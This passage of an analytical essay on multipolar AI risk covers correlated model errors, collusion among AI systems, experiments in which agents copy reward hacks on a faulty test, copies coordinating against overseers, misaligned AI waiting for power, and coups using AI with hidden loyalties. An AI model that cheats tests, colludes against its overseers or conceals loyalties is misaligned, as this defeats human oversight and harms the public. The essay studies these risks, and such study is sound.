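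Naam thinks software defenders will win in the long run, but that break-ins will get worse first because attackers adopt new tools faster. The incidents of 2026 lend some support to both parts of this forecast, since Anthropic's models broke into organisations that didn't notice, while OpenAI used its own models to repair its defences. A large AI company can make such repairs within weeks, but a hospital that runs old software on hundreds of machines probably can't.

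Biology is harder for the defender, because designing a defence is only a small part of the work. In January 2020, Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genome. American regulators authorised the vaccine in December, after more than 1.5 million people had died of the disease worldwide. An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved only those first few days. Trials, manufacturing and delivery took most of the year, while the virus spread on its own.

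An attacker faces physical obstacles too, since someone has to make the pathogen and keep it alive. Defenders can also prepare without knowing what is coming, for instance by stockpiling good masks, filtering indoor air and checking orders for synthetic DNA. But these measures have to be in place before the attack. An aligned AI that discovers a rival's plan after the pathogen is released may identify the right defenses months too late to set them up.

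The argument that rival AI systems can keep one another in check has a serious gap, because it may not cover attacks on people. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model AIs attacking each other, mainly through computer networks, and they acknowledge that their model doesn't fit an attack on humanity. Aligned systems might secure their own servers perfectly and still be unable to protect the people they are meant to serve, whose vulnerabilities can't be fixed with a software update.

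### Shared mistakes

The figure of 65 per cent is based on the assumption that whether one system is aligned is independent of whether another is. Nobody can check this directly, but researchers have measured whether language models make the same mistakes on tests.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, they did so 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figure was 42 per cent against an expected 13 per cent. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did accurate models from different companies.

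Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Two good models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the measure subtracts the agreement one would expect by chance:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 0 means two models agree as often as unrelated models of the same accuracy would, and higher values mean their mistakes overlap more. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes.

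They also found that a model acting as judge gives higher marks to models that resemble it. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67 per cent of those from a more accurate Llama model. This bias remained after they allowed for differences in accuracy. The bias is a problem for Naam's proposal that developers use each other's AIs as checks, because a checker tends to miss the mistakes it would make itself.

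Newer models have not grown apart. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers was better. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

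*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. With three judges and a correlation of 0.56, the result is 1.4. Frontier models from different providers shared errors about as much as three Gemini models did.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, got a similar result for nine models from seven families, which were worth only 2.2 independent judges on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. At the correlation Kohli measured, the formula limits the models' combined worth to 2.6 independent judges, however many more of the same kind were added. Questions that are hard for everybody explained only a small part of the overlap.

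People also share errors, though apparently fewer than AI models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

If alignment failures overlapped as much as these mistakes, ten AIs might be equivalent to only about two independent ones. The chance that at least one is aligned would then be 1 − 0.9<sup>2</sup>, or 19 per cent, instead of 65. This is only a rough illustration, because models that make the same mistakes on a test may still have different goals. However, the main reason to expect shared mistakes is that developers use similar data and methods, and this applies to goals as well. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) uses an exploratory analysis to consider which alignment techniques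 would fail under the same conditions. It recommends more research on techniques that are unlikely to fail when the leading ones do.

One reliable system among many is also of little use if nobody can tell which one it is. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, less often than the best single model (90.5 per cent). When models were wrong, they usually chose the same wrong answer and so outvoted the models that were right. Misaligned systems would be harder to identify than mistaken ones, because they might imitate the aligned one.

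### What diversity can still do

Shared errors reduce the value of having several systems but don't remove it. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which several programmers independently wrote the same missile-defence program. They had AI agents from several companies write 48 working versions in three programming languages, and ran each version on a million test cases. Two or more versions failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent.

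Ron and colleagues then combined the programs into every group of three and let each group vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group failed 419 times. Voting removed the unusual faults but not the common ones. Many of the agents had made the same geometrical mistake, confusing the circle that passes through three points with the smallest circle that contains them. When two programs in a group shared this mistake, they outvoted the third.

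Choosing models that write less alike can also reduce the overlap in their failures. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by how well a compression program could use one model's text to shorten another's. This method detects similarities in how models write, even when they write about different things. Excess shared failure was 48 per cent lower among the least similar pairs than among the most similar ones. A developer or regulator could use such a test to choose a model to check another, which would be better than assuming that models from different companies fail independently.

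The models that differ most from frontier models are often weaker, which limits their value as checks. Hossain and colleagues found that frontier models shared few errors with small open-weight ones, and that adding five small models to six frontier models doubled the independent information. But the majority vote of all eleven was 91.5 per cent accurate, compared with 93.3 per cent for a panel of just GPT, Claude and Grok. A weak model may catch something that three strong ones miss, but it will also raise many false alarms and may be unable to understand a plan made by a much stronger system.

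Random test questions may also understate the harm from a small overlap in AI systems' blind spots, because an attacker can choose where to strike. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) discusses software that one AI writes, a second protects and a third tests for weaknesses. If all three come from similar models, they may overlook the same flaw, and inputs designed to fool one model often fool others with a similar structure. A misaligned AI that knew its rivals' common blind spots could plan to exploit them.

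### Collusion by design and by imitation

Collusion means that AI systems, or copies of one system, cooperate against the interests of the people overseeing them. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks people can prevent it with the right arrangements. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argues that collusion gets harder as the systems become more diverse. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he asks what conditions would make collusion a losing strategy even for an entirely selfish superintelligence.

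Suppose the keepers ask one AI to design a computer chip and twenty others to look for faults in it, with a reward for any that finds one. If the first AI hides a weakness in the design, its plot works only if all twenty keep quiet. Even if each has a 90 per cent chance of keeping quiet, and they decide independently, the chance that all twenty will is only 12 per cent. They can't easily agree on a plan beforehand if the keepers stop them from communicating and never tell them who else is checking.

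The argument is weaker with two systems, because each has just one other to predict. It is weaker still with twenty copies of one model, which may all reason their way to the same decision without communicating. Drexler's claim is also about question-answering systems in a setting people control. It is less reassuring about commercial AIs that deal with each other every day on the open internet, or about tests like OpenAI's in July, where copies that were supposed to be separate found a way to coordinate.

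AI systems may also pick up bad behaviour from each other without colluding. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, each a separate working session of one of six commercial models. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was faulty, so every correct solution failed it. Their instructions were not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

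Agents in a team could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions. In most experiments, an automatic check labelled each entry as accepted or rejected. The following results are for GPT-5.6 Luna, the OpenAI model that Vaid used in the first fourteen experiments.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No other agent's work | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled as accepted | 94% |
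| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

The record showed agents that the system tolerated cheating, and it gave them working code for a problem on which no honest solution passed. Agents copied the same code far more often when the record marked it as accepted. But many also copied a rejected cheat, so catching a cheat wasn't enough to stop the copying if other agents could still see how it worked.

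Vaid tested how far cheating would spread in 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. One agent in each network cheated in every round. Where the honest agents kept quiet, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Across all the networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules.

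Agents that stayed in one conversation were slower to stop cheating. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat in the record for one problem, 70 per cent cheated on the next, even though its record was empty. Among agents whose first record had also been empty, 32 per cent cheated on the second problem. Most of this difference disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Restarting agents between tasks might therefore be an easy precaution.

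Honest agents could limit the damage if they spoke up in time. After an honest teammate warned the group about the faulty test, 20 per cent of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82 per cent copied one the system had already accepted. In another experiment, with one cheater and no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated when no one warned them, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

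Someone must also have the power to act on warnings. The technology site tbreak describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which about a quarter of a group of AI agents objected to fake mathematical proofs, some by checking other agents' work and others by filing complaints. The agents had no way to enforce their objections, and the fake proofs kept spreading.

Vaid's results count against relying on many copies of one model to police each other, but they are weaker evidence against relying on rival models. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Every OpenAI model in the study cheated more after seeing one. Rival systems need differences like this to keep one another in check, and a developer who used Claude to check GPT's work in this setting would have learned about the problem. But the difference between companies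 may not be stable. Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats from its teammates far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Rival companies' AIs also wouldn't normally share a record of each other's work, though they might still meet in public code or joint projects. Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control AI, suggests that training models to work in teams may teach them to comply with other AIs' requests and copy their behavior. Some of these habits could help them work together but also make them easy to lead astray. Vaid's study used small programming tasks with a known fault, and the agents had little to gain or lose. An AI might be more careful about joining a rival's attempt to seize power, or it might have much stronger reasons to join.

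### Bargains that leave humans out

Many alignment researchers doubt that a balance of power between superintelligences would protect people, even if the systems were very different. Two misaligned AIs with different goals would still share an interest in avoiding a war that would destroy much of what they both want. They could agree to divide the world's resources, just as people with very different aims often make deals. Humans would get a share only if they could offer something or make trouble, and against two superintelligences they might be unable to do either.

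Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein apply the political scientist James Fearon's argument about human wars to AIs. Rational enemies should nearly always prefer a deal to a fight, but they can fail to reach one for two reasons. They may have private information about their strength and a motive to lie about it, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep the deal. Both problems could arise between AIs. If one AI is ahead and its lead is growing, its rival gains little by handing over resources now, because the leader will be even better placed to attack later.

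This makes a stable bargain less likely, but that doesn't help humans much. If the AIs can't make a deal, they may fight, leaving people as the bystanders Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein worried about. Superintelligences might also establish trust better than states do, for instance by letting each other inspect their code. Humanity benefits only if the AIs can keep peace with each other without excluding people from it.

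A better reply is that the bargaining could begin before the AIs control the world. At first, people will own the data centres and power stations and will be able to switch systems off. An AI that hears of a plot can then join it and risk being betrayed or caught, or report it to people who can reward it and stop the others. Drexler's argument and Vaid's findings about early warnings are persuasive in this situation. Even one aligned system could be valuable, because it would report the plot without a reward.

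The reply weakens as people hand more of that control to AIs. Once AIs run the factories, the networks and much of the military, an AI gains less by informing on others to humans, who may no longer be able to protect it or act on its information. A misaligned AI that expected this would do better to behave well and wait. Rivals watching for early moves could make it wait longer, but it would still have a reason to wait.

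## What can go wrong among many AI systems when none of them rebels?

AI systems can do harm together even when each one does what its owner wants. Programs that collect training data for language models have knocked some small code-hosting websites offline, as Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) mention in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. Each program was only downloading pages for its company, but together they sent more traffic than the sites could handle. Aligning each program more closely with its company's wishes would not have helped, and neither would containing it, because downloading pages was its job.

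### Miscoordination and conflict

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, divide failures among AI agents into three classes:

- Miscoordination means that agents share a goal but fail to act together.
- Conflict means that agents with different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for some of them and worse for none. This includes wars, but also overfishing.
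- Collusion includes any cooperation between agents that people want to compete, even without a plot. When German petrol stations adopted pricing software, for example, margins rose by 28 per cent in markets with two competitors.

To test for miscoordination, Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, which told drivers to move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, which told them to move left. Either rule works if everyone follows it. Together, the two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, while copies without the special training failed in two. The test was set up in a way that made a clash very likely, so it shows how such failures can happen but not how often they would. The researchers expect AIs to coordinate better as they get better at communicating, except when there is no time to communicate.

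Conflict may be harder to prevent. In a test called GovSim, groups of AI agents shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution, and each agent gained by taking more than its share. Hammond and colleagues report that the best of 15 models kept the resource from collapsing only 54 per cent of the time. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most of these failures to poor reasoning about long-term consequences, which better models might fix.

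Other experiments suggest that intelligence isn't enough to make agents cooperate. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) studied agents that could help each other without giving anything up. Some didn't, even when told to cooperate, and more capable models sometimes helped less. Their private reasoning showed that they often treated the task as a competition. Tiny rewards for helping changed the behaviour of models that understood the task but wouldn't cooperate, and explicit procedures helped models that struggled to carry it out. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) sensibly concludes that a model's cooperation depends on the setting, which tests therefore need to specify.

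Letting agents make their own rules doesn't reliably solve the problem either. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) tested this with newer small and mid-sized models in a variant of GovSim. In one of its games, groups of Qwen 3.5 Flash agents lasted an average of 2.8 rounds, while groups of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents lasted 10.8.

### Critch's production web

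The AI researcher Andrew Critch takes this kind of failure to its extreme in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In his main scenario, humanity dies out although no person or AI sets out to cause it:

1. Competing technology companies sell software that can manage staff and recommend business decisions. Managers find that it can do nearly all of their work.
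2. Companies that rely on it make better deals, and make them faster. The others have to adopt it or fall behind.
3. Mostly automated companies in construction, materials, property and utilities begin to trade with each other. Together with robotic manufacturers, they can soon operate without anything from outside this "production web".
4. Software and robots replace almost all the remaining workers, who get generous retirement packages.
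5. Banks are too slow for these companies, so they switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the records they relied on. It is also hard to bring a legal case, because competition law looks for harm to consumers and goods are extremely cheap.
6. By the time people agree that the companies no longer serve them, the factories are well defended and everyone depends on them for basic needs.
7. The companies use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

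Critch then changes the details. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate too and governments demand better reports, but some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies, and stricter countries have to follow or lose influence. The ending is the same each time. Critch calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process" because it reaches the same result whoever carries out the steps. Shutting down or realigning one company wouldn't stop it, because a competitor would take over its business. He therefore wants people to reduce the competitive pressure as well as align each AI.

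He applies the same reasoning to war. Suppose two countries each deter the other with a system that detects attacks and retaliates automatically. A false alarm could then start a catastrophic war. Putting a person in charge of the response makes no difference if that person has orders to retaliate whenever the system reports an attack.

The last two steps of the production web scenario are the most open to doubt. Shareholders need oxygen too, so an AI that served them well would warn them about a shortage and spend heavily to prevent it. The scenario also describes the companies' real objectives as opaque products of their training, which sounds like ordinary misalignment.

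Critch has replied that alignment comes in degrees. A board that regularly checks its automated chief executive's decisions keeps the AI closely aligned but slows the company down. The board may tell the AI to stop asking for approval because other boards have done the same. Every board would prefer all the companies to slow down, but they have no agreement to do so, and competition law may hinder one.

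This scenario plausibly explains how owners could lose track of their companies. It explains extinction less convincingly, because the owners would have to fail to agree on protecting the air they all breathe, even with very capable AIs available to negotiate for them. The scenario is more convincing as a threat to people who own no shares, because a company could serve its shareholders perfectly while pricing everyone else out of land and water.

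### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from companies to states and culture. It argues that these systems serve people because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because the systems can't run without human work. In the United States, wages have made up about 60 per cent of the economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. If AI does the work, these systems no longer depend on human work and become harder for people to steer.

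Each step in their argument depends on a further assumption.

| Step | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| AI replaces most human work. | AI becomes a better or cheaper substitute at almost everything, including any new jobs that appear. |
| People lose influence over the economy. | Most people don't own enough capital or receive enough other income to make up for lost wages. |
| States pay less attention to their citizens. | States served citizens largely because they needed their taxes, labour and military service. |
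| Culture becomes more harmful to people. | AI can create and spread ideas without depending on healthy human communities. |
| Each of these changes makes the others worse. | Those who gain influence in one area use it in the others faster than people can respond. |

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but have little say over what happens. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford food and land because AI-run businesses can pay more for the same resources. Critch's scenario leads to the absolute kind. The relative kind is considerably more likely because it requires much less to go wrong.

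The assumption about states has some historical support. Governments that live on oil revenue rely less on taxing their citizens and are often less accountable to them. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. Democratic governments also look after retired people, who do little paid work, because they vote, though it helps that workers expect to retire one day. Strong institutions can apparently outlast the economic conditions that helped create them, but nobody knows how long they would last if almost everyone stopped working.

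The obvious remedy is to tax AI companies and share the money. Kulveit and colleagues think this would shift the problem to the state, because citizens would depend on a government that no longer depended on them. That is a real danger, but citizens who can vote would still be in a much better position with a guaranteed income than without one.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that scenarios of this kind also assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. For much of that time, people could interrupt it, because they would still elect governments that could tax AI or refuse permission for new data centres. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their wealth to prevent such measures, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Many governments did eventually restrict smoking, but only after millions of deaths. A similar delay with AI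 would be more dangerous if people were losing the means to respond in the meantime.

### Selection among copies

Competition could also change the AIs themselves. Suppose many AIs can copy themselves, and some put all their resources into expansion while others spend part of theirs on people. The first group would grow faster and eventually outnumber the second, even if nearly all the AIs had been aligned at the start.

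Selection among AIs requires them to differ in ways that they pass on to their copies and that affect how many copies run. At present, somebody has to pay for the hardware, so customers and developers largely decide which AIs spread. The process is more like dog breeding than natural selection. It favours AIs that people want to use, but what those people want can be bad for everyone else.

Willis and colleagues tested this with strategies written by Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each of 512 simulated users had an assistant instructed to act either for the group or for its user. Users compared results and were more likely to copy the model and instructions of someone who had done better. When they played in larger groups, selfish instructions took over and the groups did badly.

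One of the games shows why. Each player can keep one unit of money or put it into a common fund, which doubles the money and divides it equally among all the players. If everyone contributes, each player gets 2, and if nobody does, each gets 1. But a player in a group of *n* gets back only 2/*n* of their own contribution, which is 0.5 in a group of four and about 0.03 in a group of 64. Each assistant obeyed its user, so nothing was wrong with any of them individually.

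Selection doesn't always lead to selfishness. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which later generations of agents inherited successful strategies. Groups of Claude agents kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time, while cooperation among GPT-4 agents started at about 70 per cent and fell. Those agents played in pairs, which makes it easy to reward a helpful partner or punish a selfish one. In the larger games that Willis and colleagues studied, players knew only how many others had cooperated, so they couldn't tell whom to punish. Willis and colleagues say their results show where selection pressure leads, rather than predict what will happen.

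Even where expansionist AIs have an advantage, its size matters. Suppose two populations of AIs start equal. One reinvests everything, while the other spends a fixed share of its income on people and grows proportionally more slowly. The table shows how large the second population would be relative to the first.

| Share spent on people | After the first has doubled 10 times | After it has doubled 20 times |
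|---|---|---|
| 1% | 93% | 87% |
| 10% | 50% | 25% |
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% |

AIs that spend 1 per cent of their income looking after people barely fall behind in the time it takes their rivals to grow a millionfold. Those that spend 50 per cent still grow about a thousandfold, but become insignificant in comparison. The cost would probably be a small share of a very large economy, because people's basic needs don't grow with it. Selection alone is therefore a weak reason to expect people to lose everything. But this assumes that the faster-growing AIs can't seize what the others own. If they can, even a small lead could be dangerous.

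### General ability without a single system

Containment also assumes that there is a particular system to contain. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that AGI might first appear in a network of more limited agents, which they call "patchwork AGI". In their example, one agent finds company filings for a financial report, another extracts the figures, a third analyses them, and a fourth assigns the work and writes the summary. None of the four could produce the report alone.

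Tomašev and colleagues expect networks of specialised agents to form because such agents are cheaper than one model that can do everything, and because common standards make them easy to connect. General ability could build up gradually as agents gain skills, or suddenly when somebody introduces a better program for dividing up tasks, and there might be no clear moment when it arrives. They suggest watching for groups that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone, and for clusters of agents that keep working closely together. Sealing off one agent would achieve little, since the others could replace it.

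Part of their case is already out of date. They wrote that most models couldn't complete software tasks that take people longer than about three hours, but the leading models now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This makes it less likely that a network of weak agents will reach general ability before any single system does. Their concern about groups still applies, because stronger systems can also pool their abilities, as the copies of OpenAI's models did in July.

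### Controlled markets for agents

Because there is no single system to contain, Tomašev and colleagues propose putting boundaries around the market in which agents trade. Agents would work in an environment separated from the open internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure except for monitored connections. Each agent would have to pass safety tests and carry an identity linked to a legal owner. Before taking on a risky job, it would deposit money that it would lose if it behaved maliciously or negligently. Automatic circuit breakers would slow or stop trading when activity became dangerous, and outside regulators and insurers would oversee the whole market.

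Prices could also discourage harm. For instance, an agent that fills a shared database with near-duplicates makes searching slower and less accurate for everyone. The market could charge a high fee for adding text that is 95 per cent redundant and a low fee for adding something new. The agent would then pay for damage it otherwise has no reason to consider.

These measures address several of the failures in the experiments. For example, a permanent identity makes it possible to punish selfish agents, which the players in the large games couldn't do because they were anonymous. Tomašev and colleagues also acknowledge serious difficulties. The market, like any contained system, needs connections to the outside that could leak, and people can't check millions of transactions. Safety measures cost money, which gives careless agents an advantage unless customers pay extra for certified ones. Whoever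 controls the central infrastructure could disable the safeguards or use them as a weapon.

The proposal would also need to cover more than one country. In Critch's version with stricter regulators, companies moved to places with looser rules. Tomašev and colleagues call for international standards for this reason, but nobody has yet agreed to them.

### What law can already do

Societies have long experience with large companies, which are powerful agents that compete with each other and don't share the public's goals. The law can hold a company responsible for harm without tracing every harmful act to a particular employee. Tomašev and colleagues see this as a model for holding groups of AI agents liable. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who advised Critch on his essay, commented as tkgilbert that market structure explains this kind of failure better than the choices of individual firms do. That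 structure includes monopolies, regulation and unions, and governments already have tools for changing them.

Financial markets show both the value and the limits of this approach. On May 6, 2010, American shares lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Hammond and colleagues note that trading algorithms made the crash worse, although later studies found that the algorithms didn't cause it. Prices recovered most of the loss that day, and within weeks regulators introduced automatic pauses in trading for individual shares.

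Regulators could learn from this crash because it was obvious, brief and reversible. They would have a harder time with a slow loss of human influence, in which no single event causes enough alarm to prompt a response, or with businesses that change faster than people can write rules. AI could help regulators keep up, but then government too would rely less on human judgement, which is part of what worries Kulveit and colleagues. The existence of law is a good reason to doubt that interactions between AIs must end in disaster, but it gives us less reason to think that today's laws are adequate.

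### One supplier with many customers

A single project that sold its services widely would still face most of these harms, because copies of one model can damage each other's work even without a rival. Both drivers in the test of miscoordination were versions of GPT-3.5. Hammond and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, then answer questions about them. It answered about 96 per cent correctly at first but fewer than 60 per cent after eight rewrites.

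Conflict would also remain, because customers have different interests. Two companies that hire copies of the same AI still compete for the same land, and each copy helps its company win. Critch's scenario requires many competing companies, but they could all buy their software from one supplier. Replacing workers with AI would also weaken their bargaining power, whether one project or fifty had built it.

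If thousands of businesses used one model, they could more often make the same mistakes. In *scaling sameness*, the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, warns that such mistakes can look like success because several agents check the work and all confidently agree.

A single supplier could impose rules on everyone, which is an important advantage. It could require every automated chief executive to report regularly to a human board. No company would fall behind by obeying, since its competitors would have to do the same and couldn't switch to a less strict supplier. This would solve the problem that Critch's boards couldn't solve among themselves. Copies of one model might also find it easier to cooperate. Hammond and colleagues describe how an agent could decide to cooperate because it expects a similar agent to make the same choice.

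The supplier might not use its position this way. It would earn more as companies handed over more work, so it would have a financial reason to leave the boards out. A regulator could impose the same reporting rule on several suppliers, if it could enforce the rule and companies couldn't avoid it by moving abroad or running an open-weight model.

Sealing the system and rationing its use would prevent more of these harms than merging the suppliers would. A few copies answering questions for a small group of keepers couldn't replace most workers or run a self-contained economy. But the public would benefit far less from the AI, and the keepers would decide who benefited.

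## What does a single project do to the balance of power among people?

If a single project successfully contains a superintelligence, its keepers have a monopoly on using it, because the measures that stop the AI from escaping also prevent outsiders from getting access. The keepers choose the questions, read the answers and decide who hears about them, and they hold the only records of what they asked.

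The people who control the only powerful AI can use their monopoly without releasing it from containment. They could ask the AI which companies to buy, how to win an election or how to blind another country's radar, and then carry out the advice themselves.

A monopoly on capability is not in itself a disaster. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that anyone who predicts a disaster has to explain how the influence a monopoly brings would become harmful and why the usual ways of correcting it would fail.

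### What rivals do for everyone else

Forethought examines how merging the Western AI projects would affect the balance of power. Rival companies have the expertise to notice when one of them abuses its position, and a commercial reason to expose it. If a company claims its model gives neutral political advice, a competitor's engineers can test that claim much better than a newspaper can. After a merger, most of the people able to detect such abuses would work for the same employer.

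A merger would also leave everyone else with less access to AI. Competing companies have to sell good products cheaply because their customers can leave, while a monopolist can charge more, sell a weaker version or keep the best model for itself. The loss would grow as AI improved, because people without access would fall further behind those who had it. Under strict containment, almost nobody outside the project could use the system.

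The merged project would probably also be closer to the US government. Forethought expects the government to work with every leading project, but the president and other officials have limited time, so they could be more involved in one project than in each of five. The project would gain access to the state's money and other resources, and the project and the government would become less independent of each other.

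### Routes to a coup

People who seize power have always needed help. In August 1991, the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted an elite unit to storm the Russian parliament building. Its officers refused, and the coup collapsed within three days. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove the need for such help, even in an established democracy.

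A head of state could seize power openly by replacing soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the head of state. Someone inside an AI project could do it secretly by training systems that pass their safety tests but later help that person take control. If AI does most AI research by then, systems with a hidden loyalty could pass it on to their successors without any human noticing. A small group could also keep the best AI for itself and use its skill at hacking, weapons design or political strategy to build up power until nobody could stop the group.

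Rivals and containment protect against different routes.

| Route | Would rival projects block it? | Would strict containment block it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI openly loyal to one leader | Hardly, because the leader can choose a willing supplier | Yes, as long as the AI stays out of the army and the ministries |
| AI with hidden loyalties | Partly, because outside experts can look for them | Mostly, though a sealed AI could still write software that others install |
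| Exclusive access to the best AI | Yes, if rivals are close behind and other people can use their systems | No, it creates the exclusive access |

Competition could help a leader who wants obedient AI. The US Department of Defense designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the department use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). When one company refuses, a government can go to a competitor. A sole supplier's refusal would be harder to get around, but it would also give the government more reason to take over the supplier.

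Davidson and his co-authors recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Suppose an army buys from three companies instead of one, and each has a 5 per cent chance of having hidden a loyalty in its systems. The chance that at least one has done so is 14 per cent, but the chance that at least two have is only 0.7 per cent. Using three suppliers protects against a plot that needs most of the army, but it makes a plot that needs only a third of the army more likely. Many coups have succeeded with a small part of the armed forces because the rest stayed in their barracks, so the loyal systems would also have to be ready to intervene.

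Containing a single powerful AI gives the people who control it exclusive access to its capabilities. Of the routes to concentrated power, this is the one that competition limits most. Competition doesn't prevent exclusive access completely, since every leading developer has internal models that outsiders can't use. But the advantage lasts only until a competitor catches up, which currently takes months.

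An attempted coup would also make it more likely that humans lose control of AI. The plotters would have to give their AI systems a lot of freedom, and they couldn't ask many people to supervise the systems, because those people might object to the coup. A misaligned AI could help with the coup and then keep the power for itself.

### Well-meaning keepers

Some critics compare a single project to the One Ring in Tolkien's novels, which is so powerful that wise characters refuse to take it even for good purposes. Part of their objection applies even if the people who control the project are never cruel, because everyone else would still depend on their permission. The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could stop being kind at any time.

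Even if the people controlling a contained AI start out good, they might not stay that way. Nobody knows how to make a person reliably decent, any more than an AI. Societies function despite this because most people have roughly similar amounts of power and depend on others who can criticise them, refuse to help or leave. Someone with overwhelming power no longer feels that pressure, and the role would attract people who already wanted power. This is a plausible account of how power corrupts, though it gives little idea of how long corruption would take or how many people could resist it.

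Even if the keepers remained honest, a single project would be a single point of failure. If one of five companies trains its model badly or appoints a reckless chief executive, its customers can move to another, but if there is only one company, the same mistake affects everybody. The danger is greatest when a monopoly has opened its system to the whole economy, because hospitals and banks would then depend on it, whereas few people would notice if a sealed system with a hundred users stopped working.

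A single project could also fix one set of values for a very long time. A project founded in 1850 by the most respected people in London would probably have given its AI views on women's rights that most people there now reject. People have changed their minds since then partly because no one could stop them from arguing and trying other ways of living. Forethought expects concentrated power to allow less of this. The bigger problem is that a few people can decide what the model will refuse and nobody can offer an alternative. Having only one model matters less, because it can serve users who disagree, as today's models do.

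### Zuckerberg's case for distribution

In August 2026, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay against concentrated control of AI. He argues that no single superintelligence could be benevolent to everyone, because people want incompatible things and it would have to put some people's values ahead of others'. He proposes giving everyone a superintelligent agent that pursues that person's goals, and he expects safety to come from these agents, and the people behind them, checking each other. On this view, the most dangerous thing a laboratory can do is train a powerful model and keep it for itself, even in the name of safety, which fairly describes the old proposal to build one AI and seal it off.

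In Zuckerberg's main example, a person with the only superintelligent lawyer would win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now. The example works well because a lawsuit has two sides, a judge and strict rules about what each side may do, but many conflicts have none of these. People with equal access to a model can also have unequal power. Meta plans to offer a free version and auction additional computing power, so a landlord who could afford a thousand copies of the lawyer would have an advantage over a tenant with one.

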